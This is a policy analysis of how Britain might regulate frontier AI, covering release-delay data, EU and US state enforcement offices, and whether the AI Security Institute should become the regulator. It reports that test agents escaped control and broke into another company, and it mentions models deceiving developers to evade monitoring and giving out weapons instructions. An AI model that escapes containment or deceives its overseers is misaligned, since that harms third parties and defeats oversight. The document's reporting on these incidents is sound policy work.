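The fear of losing access to frontier models was central to Jonathan Reynolds's objection on the BBC on 6 December 2026. Constantin reports that he also argued that no single country could pass a law of this kind on its own, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. His underlying point, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), is that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

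Reynolds is right that a British law could not slow the race between American and Chinese companies, but most of the MPs' proposals have a more modest aim. Liam Byrne and his committee want Parliament to set terms for AI sold in Britain, such as requiring safety evidence before release, much as it already sets safety standards for foreign cars. Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, would go further with a bill to ban developing superintelligent AI, as a first step towards international rules. Ministers refused to support the bill in September, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

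The day before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, reports that MI6 is tracking whether AI could speed up access to chemical and biological weapons or help attacks on critical infrastructure. Metreweli wanted this testing to become routine but did not propose a legal duty, so Reynolds could share her goal and still oppose the MPs' method.

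A British regulator cannot stop a company releasing a model in California. Under the MPs' method, if the company refuses a test, the most the regulator can do is keep the model out of Britain, which is what Reynolds wants to avoid. The threat works only if the company would rather take the test than lose British customers. It probably would if the test took a week and protected trade secrets. If the test could delay a worldwide launch by three months, the company might launch everywhere else first and come to Britain later, or not at all.

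A UK rule is less likely to drive developers away if it matches a duty they already have elsewhere. For example, a developer that has written an incident report for California could send British officials a copy with almost no extra work. Developers may also face compulsory review at home. According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that the Trump administration had issued an executive order that week requiring such review for new frontier models.

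Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials also worry a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. A company that now voluntarily shows AISI unfinished models might show a regulator only what the law required. But voluntary access is already unreliable, since ministers had to spend several weeks in the autumn negotiating to keep it. A statute could guarantee more access than AISI would get after a dispute with a company, though less than it gets when relations are good.

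The US government could also retaliate through trade on a developer's behalf, even if the developer values the British market enough to comply. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, press reports linked the delay of the British AI bill in early 2025 to a wish to align with Washington and avoid tariffs.

### What the release delays show

The best evidence on whether regulation keeps models out of Britain is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

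Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. No model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, reached the UK late. The only one to reach the EU late was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web version arrived 71 days late, although European software developers could build on the model from the start.

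The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. In nine others the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers were judging companies' motives from outside. A company that isn't ready to launch may find it convenient to blame the regulator, and public sources may contain no other explanation.

The comparison between Britain and the EU is more persuasive. Their data protection laws are similar, but the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If they are right, a vague law can cause more delay than a strict one that companies understand.

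So the study makes it likely that regulation caused most of the delays, but this was mainly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) emphasises the same finding. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays, but its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. The study therefore cannot show how developers would respond to a safety law with real penalties, in Europe or in Britain.

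Elle Smith uses the 7% figure as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access. That is reasonable for the period as a whole, but the delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation, and Britain cannot avoid that barrier by declining to pass a law.

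### Working with other countries

Britain would have more leverage if it acted with other countries, because a developer may be able to give up one market but not ten. The simplest form of cooperation is shared testing. In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Shared testing lets the developer deal with one set of testers instead of several, and a small country learns things it could not have found out alone. But the testers still need the developer's consent unless one of the governments can require the tests.

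Britain could also accept another regulator's findings. The MHRA has done something similar since January 2024, with a faster route for medicines that certain trusted foreign regulators have approved. An AI regulator could accept a safety framework or an audit that a developer prepared for the EU or an American state, and ask only for what is missing. This would answer much of Reynolds's objection, because a company that already complies elsewhere would have little extra to do. But Britain would be relying on standards it did not set and could not stop a foreign government from weakening. The foreign regulator might also be unable to share the confidential evidence behind its decision.

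A broader agreement could set common rules. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Companies that signed can still decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

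Burnham hopes for more from the Manchester Compact, the agreement he plans for Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 is attractive because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. These could be useful if they define what counts as an incident, how quickly a developer must report it and what access a tester needs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is asking for evidence on how Britain could use the presidency to secure a global convention.

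Britain would need its own law even if a compact succeeded. An agreement between governments binds companies only once the governments impose its terms, usually by legislation. And if no country may act until all have agreed, reluctant countries have little reason to hurry. Reynolds's argument therefore supports coordinating a British law with others more than it supports never having one.

### Open-weight models

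None of the four hooks works well on a foreign developer that gives its model away. Such a developer may have no British customers, office or government contract. A hospital can download the model from an American website and run it on its own computers without the developer knowing. The regulator could tell the hospital to stop using the model, but the developer would lose nothing.

Metreweli called the release of a model "a one-way door". Alibaba said in August 2026 that its Qwen models had been downloaded more than three billion times in six months (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). Many of those downloads will be repeats or automated, but copies are plainly all over the world.

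After an open-weight model is released, AISI can still download it and test it without anyone's permission, with deeper access than developers usually give to their closed models. AISI can warn hospitals and banks about what it finds, and the regulator could restrict how essential services use the model.

Britain cannot legally compel a Chinese developer with no business in Britain to have a model tested before its weights become public. It needs the cooperation of the developer or the Chinese government. Metreweli proposed talking to China about crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing, while acknowledging that China poses a challenge to British security. Until such talks succeed, British hospitals and banks will have to prepare for models that no British official has seen before release.

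## What have the EU and US states built to enforce their AI laws?

The companies that a British law would cover already have to deal with officials in Brussels and several American states. The EU has one office with wide powers over general-purpose models, the EU's term for foundation models. California and New York each have an office that collects developers' reports and an elected attorney general who can take developers to court. Illinois will rely partly on private auditors. As of early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under any of these laws, so Britain can learn more from how they are designed than from their results.

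### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Like AISI, it has no legal personality. But the EU's AI Act gives the Commission statutory powers over developers, and the office's staff do most of the work of using them.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not these powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for Alphabet would be about $12 billion. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to the model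 or its source code and appoint outside experts.

The EU AI Act's duties on developers are short and general. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers can sign it or show another way that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

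The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them promote the use of AI or manage research funding, so far fewer supervise developers. The office's money comes from the Commission's general budget, which makes the cost of supervision hard to isolate. The office gets some of its testing skill from outside. In 2025 it offered contractors about €9 million to help evaluate dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

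A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. A separate Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected its co-chairs on 16 November, more than three months after the enforcement powers began.

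The EU's AI Office itself moved faster, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, says the office was very cooperative before August. In its requests, the office assumed that developers had used that time to prepare their documents, and it asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models.

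The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and one about copyright. The copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. A developer that gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches the AI Act's main duties.

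The Commission's tone sharpened on 11 September, when a spokesman told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could in extreme cases withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

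Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models inside a test. The Commission can argue that a developer must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. A court may have to decide. Parliament could avoid this dispute by stating that a British law applies from the start of training.

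### California

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can bring their own cases.

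Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reporting works, because the reports are confidential and the emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the state has not announced any case under SB 53.

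California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, but his claims rest on two laws older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The state could try to argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice, but it does not need to show a breach to win.

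SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. It forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but defines that as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused no harm on that scale. Under the older law, Bonta can make the simpler argument that OpenAI told customers it tested its models in secure conditions when it did not.

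California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the penalty could reach $5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either penalty.

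Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it less than seven weeks later. The complaint alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesman said that the company had been open about the incident and would keep working constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The court has not yet ruled.

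### New York

New York has built a more specialised office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places it inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, whose head the governor appoints. On 21 September, the state announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

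DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a statement naming its owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year. Large developers also share the cost of running the scheme.

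DIGIT will receive incident reports within 72 hours and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. DIGIT can write further reporting rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report and recommend changes to the law. But the Act does not give it a right to inspect a developer's premises, test a model or stop a release.

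Most enforcement falls to New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur these penalties by failing to follow its own safety framework. James announced a unit for AI cases on 17 November. It will also investigate potential harms and help to develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit was still hiring the next day, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones.

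It is doubtful whether this law would have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. As in California, loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, so lawyers could still be arguing about both conditions when the 72-hour reporting deadline passed.

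### Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which California and New York do not. The requirement is part of SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require such audits.

An annual audit is better for checking a company's procedures than its models. An auditor can check whether the company kept its logs, followed its framework and passed warnings to the right managers. But by the time the auditor reports on a model, customers may be using its successor. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, went from version 5 to version 5.2 between July and November 2026.

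Auditors can also get things badly wrong. Carillion, a British construction company, collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts, and the accounting regulator later fined KPMG £21 million. AI audits would be harder because evaluators of frontier models are still developing the kind of standards that financial auditors have long had. Nobody will know how valuable the Illinois audits are until 2028 at the earliest, and their value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can afford to lose a client.

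### How the arrangements compare

The table covers the three places where officials had started work by December 2026.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host institution | AI Office, inside the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services for reports; attorney general for lawsuits | DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, for registration and reports; attorney general for most penalties |
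| Independence | Part of the Commission, which is independent of national governments | Emergency office answers to the governor; voters elect the attorney general | DIGIT's parent department answers to the governor; voters elect the attorney general |
| Staff | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | No published figure for AI | First full-time hire in September 2026; attorney general's unit still hiring in November |
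| Information powers | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Compulsory reports; attorney general can issue subpoenas | Compulsory reports, which DIGIT can extend; attorney general can issue subpoenas |
| Incident deadline | Two to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
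| First enforcement | Requests for information, August 2026 | No announced case under SB 53; lawsuit under older laws, November 2026 | None possible before January 2027 |

### Policing companies that the government wants to attract

An office inside an executive body may hesitate to act against companies whose investment that body wants. The Commission wants European businesses to adopt AI and spends heavily on AI computing centres. New York's position is just as mixed, and Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) calls the state's relationship with the industry an "uneasy honeytrap". In July the governor, Kathy Hochul, halted the construction of large data centres for a year, and in November she launched an AI research centre with $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

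The EU's record shows that such an office can at least ask developers difficult questions. The AI Office took three weeks to send its first requests, and later sent more to two of the best-known American developers. But these requests carry little risk for the Commission, which has not yet had to decide whether to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use.

A case under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives some idea of how the EU might enforce its AI law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act. The American government responded by barring a former commissioner and four other Europeans from entering the country. The Commission can therefore punish an American technology company despite political pressure, but the case took two years and the fine was small for a company of X's size.

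The strongest action against a frontier developer so far came from California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is elected rather than appointed by the governor, which probably made it easier for him to sue one of the state's most valuable companies. However, an elected attorney general may choose cases for the publicity. Britain's Attorney General is a member of the government, so giving that office the same role would not provide the same independence. A British regulator inside a government department would need some other protection when ministers were courting a company it was investigating.

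### Enforcing the law without testers

California sued OpenAI without having a laboratory of its own. The state's complaint draws on OpenAI's published report, findings by outsiders and what the company told investigators. That evidence may well be enough for a case about broken promises or late reports.

The method works only after something has gone wrong in public. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. If the victim had been less alert, the company and the state might both have missed it. The complaint states that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. Lawyers cannot easily tell from redacted messages how serious the others were. They would find it even harder to judge whether a developer's evidence for a new model was good enough, as a British stop power would require.

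New York is trying to fill this gap with a new centre at Binghamton University, which will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced models and safety frameworks, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others donated $30 million. But the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give the centre access before release, so it will need their consent, as AISI does. Nobody has yet shown how the centre's findings would reach DIGIT or the attorney general in time for them to act.

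New York will have testers but no right of access, while the EU has that right but relies on contractors for some of its testing. Britain already has experienced testers in AISI but lacks a right of access, which Parliament could grant. Neither the EU nor New York has yet shown how well compulsory testing works. The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation, and a developer might challenge the first one in court.

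### Reusing documents from other regulators

A British regulator could read many of the documents because they are public. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. Developers can redact trade secrets and material that affects American national security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. A British law could require them to give the regulator that version in confidence.

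Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are harder to get because they are confidential. DIGIT may pass them to "other governmental entities", but it is unclear whether that includes foreign ones. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The EU's Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement. British officials would need someone else's permission to use either route.

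Requiring the developer to send the copy would be simpler, and the RAISE Act already has a model for this. DIGIT can accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict, but the developer must then send DIGIT a copy at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. Parliament could apply the same rule to reports that developers file in Brussels or New York.

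In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to avoid duplicating the requirements of "similar democratic regimes", and pointed to the EU's code of practice. OpenAI was partly arguing for fewer rules in California, but the letter also helps the case for a British law that asks for documents the company already has, since companies could hardly object to that principle.

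Copies alone would not be enough, however, because if a break-in like the one in July does not count as an incident in New York, there may be no report to copy. Britain would still need its own definition of an incident. Foreign rules could also be struck down or replaced. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace those laws with a federal one. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that one Senate bill, from September 2026, would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Parliament should therefore list the information that a developer must provide, so that the developer would still have to give Britain the same information if a court struck down the RAISE Act.

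## Should the AI Security Institute become the regulator?

The quickest way to create a regulator might be to give legal powers to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which already has staff who know how to test frontier models, working relationships with developers and a good reputation abroad. But AISI acquired these as a body with no power to punish anyone, and people who want binding rules disagree about whether it could keep them if it gained that power.

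### What AISI does

Rishi Sunak's government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set its mission as minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced models, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Ministers argued that only governments could run the tests touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

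The same paper stated that AISI would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. A developer could therefore show AISI a model without asking for permission to sell it.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers have got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and reports that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

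Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it as any customer could. AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, or to get deeper access than customers have, because the developer keeps the model on its own computers and no law requires the developer to share access.

Since the reorganisation of July 2026, AISI has been part of the prime minister's central office. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives AISI's testers easy access to the people who set AI strategy, but it also ties them to a team whose stated remit is mostly growth and better public services.

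### Access granted, delayed and refused

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Third progress report*, from early 2024, announced that this testing had begun. By May, MPs were worried that developers had withheld some models. According to Computer Weekly, they asked ministers to name the models AISI had tested, those it could not access, and any developer that had declined to make a change.

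The arrangement then produced some solid results. The joint British and American tests of late 2024 covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks.

AISI's access to new models broke down in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had completed their own reviews. The request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*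 (2026). According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may not explain every refusal.

The Trump administration reversed its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The next day, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked to keep this access, at a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By then, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

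If a developer gives testers two weeks before a launch, a seventeen-day delay uses up all the time they have. A British law might have helped, because the White House had made a request, and a legal duty in Britain would have given the company a strong reason to resist it. The company could also have complied with both governments by launching later in Britain. If Washington had issued a binding order, the company would probably have obeyed it, whatever powers AISI had. The episode is therefore a good argument for a legal right to test models, but a weaker one for letting AISI fine developers.

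### The directors' letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026. Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day and then published the four-page letter. AISI also posted it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The directors start their argument by pointing out that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of the figures behind this argument. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

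The directors warned that highly capable AI could increasingly take over this work while people became less able to monitor it. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but concluded that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them.

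The letter was slightly more cautious than some coverage of it. The Straits Times says the letter stated that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published by Byrne, those are Burnham's own words, and he had just read a passage from the letter that called the prospect highly uncertain.

Both of Faisal's figures came from the companies. AISI can pass such figures to the prime minister, but it cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic show how they calculated them. That is awkward if the government's main warning about losing control of AI depends on how much of the work AI already does.

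### Three proposals

ControlAI proposes making AISI an independent regulator with the licensing and shutdown powers described earlier. AISI's staff would also license applications built on licensed models, and scientific advisers would help its board set thresholds. The proposal is attractive because the people who find a danger could also act on it.

Making AISI the regulator could easily reduce the amount of testing it does, because it has just over 100 technical specialists and would also have to license applications built on foundation models. A bank that built an assistant on a licensed model, for example, would need its own licence. Approval would be automatic unless the bank had made the model significantly more capable, but AISI staff would still have to run the licensing system and decide which cases qualified for automatic approval.

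ControlAI points out that the government, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, has already promised to make AISI a statutory body. That commits the government to much less than ControlAI proposes, because a statutory body can be purely advisory.

In a September 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute proposed that Parliament make AISI an advisory body independent of ministers. AISI would improve tests, promote international standards and help outside evaluators assess developers. It would advise ministers, sectoral regulators and the public, but would have no regulatory role, because enforcing rules would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. The paper compares AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards but does not prosecute breaches.

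There is a precedent in health data. The National Data Guardian, who is independent of the health department by law, issues guidance on how the NHS should handle patients' information, while the ICO holds the regulatory powers. The paper also cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. Ministers had intended it to become independent, but it never did, and the paper argues that this made it less effective. AISI was still a government unit more than two years after the paper was written.

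In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a separate regulator, with AISI supplying evidence. The committee wants legal powers over developers without losing the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that have made AISI's work possible.

The committee and the Tony Blair Institute disagree less than they seem to. The institute accepted that a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be needed, and reported a debate about whether to create it soon or give ministers interim powers first. At the time, it judged the risks from frontier models to be low and the science too immature for strict rules. The science is still immature, but it is much harder to argue that the risks are low enough to wait after AI agents broke out of a test and into another company in July 2026.

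### Would developers stop talking?

A law can compel a developer to hand over a model and its records, but it cannot easily make an engineer mention that the model did something odd last week, or make a company show testers an unfinished model months before it has to. If AISI could fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to check what the engineer planned to tell AISI before the engineer said it.

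There is some evidence that developers become guarded when they expect punishment. California's attorney general, for example, says OpenAI gave him sparse answers, although the company disputes his account. But developers also withheld models from AISI when it had no power to punish them, so denying it that power does not guarantee access.

An example with invented numbers shows how these two problems compare. Suppose developers plan to release 20 frontier models in a year, each with one serious fault, and refuse AISI access to four of them. AISI finds 80% of the faults in the models it tests when developers help willingly, but 60% when access is compulsory and developers give only the help the law requires.

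Voluntary testing would then find 12.8 faults on average (80% of 16), and compulsory testing would find 12 (60% of 20). With more than five refusals, compulsory testing would find more. It might be better even with fewer refusals, because a developer that knows its model has a serious fault has more reason to refuse a test.

Keeping the willing developers' help and compelling only the four that refuse would find the most faults, 15.2. This is the strongest argument for pairing AISI with a separate regulator. The argument depends on developers believing they can still speak freely to AISI, and they will not believe this if AISI passes every remark straight to the regulator that fines them. The law would therefore have to specify what AISI may pass on.

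### Could a regulator do without its own testers?

A regulator that relied on AISI would still need a few technical staff. Without them, it could not tell whether AISI had answered the right question, or whether a developer's objection to a test was serious. It would also need a legal right to commission tests from AISI with a deadline, because AISI is a research body and its scientists might reasonably prefer new problems to repeated checks on the same model.

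The regulator should also be able to use evaluators other than AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British companies become trusted evaluators, with the UK Accreditation Service certifying those that meet the standard. The regulator could turn to one of these companies when AISI was too busy or a developer challenged AISI's methods. The companies might be the better choice for routine checks, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff.

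Giving AISI regulatory powers as well would create a different problem, because it would have to judge its own work. If it had been the regulator when its cyber tests went wrong in July 2026, it would have had to investigate itself. It would also have a reason to defend its old test results whenever a model it had passed caused harm. A separate regulator could examine such incidents and AISI's test results more critically.

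Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would slow enforcement, because AISI would have to write up its findings and officials who did not run the tests would have to understand them before acting. In a combined body, a tester could ask the director directly to sign an order. Parliament could shorten the delay by requiring AISI to send urgent warnings immediately and by letting the regulator act on them before AISI finishes its report. A few of the regulator's staff could also work alongside AISI's testers, so that the warnings did not come as a surprise.

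### Aircraft accidents

British aviation has long separated accident investigators from the regulator. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), part of the Department for Transport, investigates crashes. By law, its job is to prevent future accidents without assigning blame. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) licenses pilots and airlines, and sets and enforces safety rules. The CAA can decline the AAIB's recommendations, but it normally has to reply within 90 days and give its reasons.

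Inspectors from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) can enter a site, take away wreckage and require witnesses to answer questions without anyone's consent, but they cannot fine an airline. Parliament could similarly give AISI a right to test models and see records, while leaving all punishment to someone else. The AAIB shows that compulsory access can be separated from the power to punish, although people arguing about AISI often treat the two as a package.

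In August 2015 a jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham air show in Sussex and killed 11 people. The police asked the High Court for some of the evidence held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The court released film from the on-board cameras but withheld the pilot's statements to investigators, because releasing them might make people less frank in future investigations. The AAIB's final report also criticised the Civil Aviation Authority's oversight of air displays, which would have been harder to do if the AAIB had been part of the Authority.

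The comparison fails in several ways. The AAIB usually investigates after an accident, whereas AISI's most useful findings come before a release, when the harm is still a prediction that the developer can plausibly deny. The AAIB issued urgent recommendations during its Shoreham investigation, but took about 18 months to publish its final report, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete.

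The CAA also has its own engineers and decades of agreed standards for aircraft. A new AI regulator would have neither, so it would depend on AISI far more than the CAA depends on the AAIB. An international treaty gives British investigators the right to join the investigation when a British-built aircraft crashes abroad, but AISI's staff would have no similar right to enter a laboratory in California.

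### From a finding to an order

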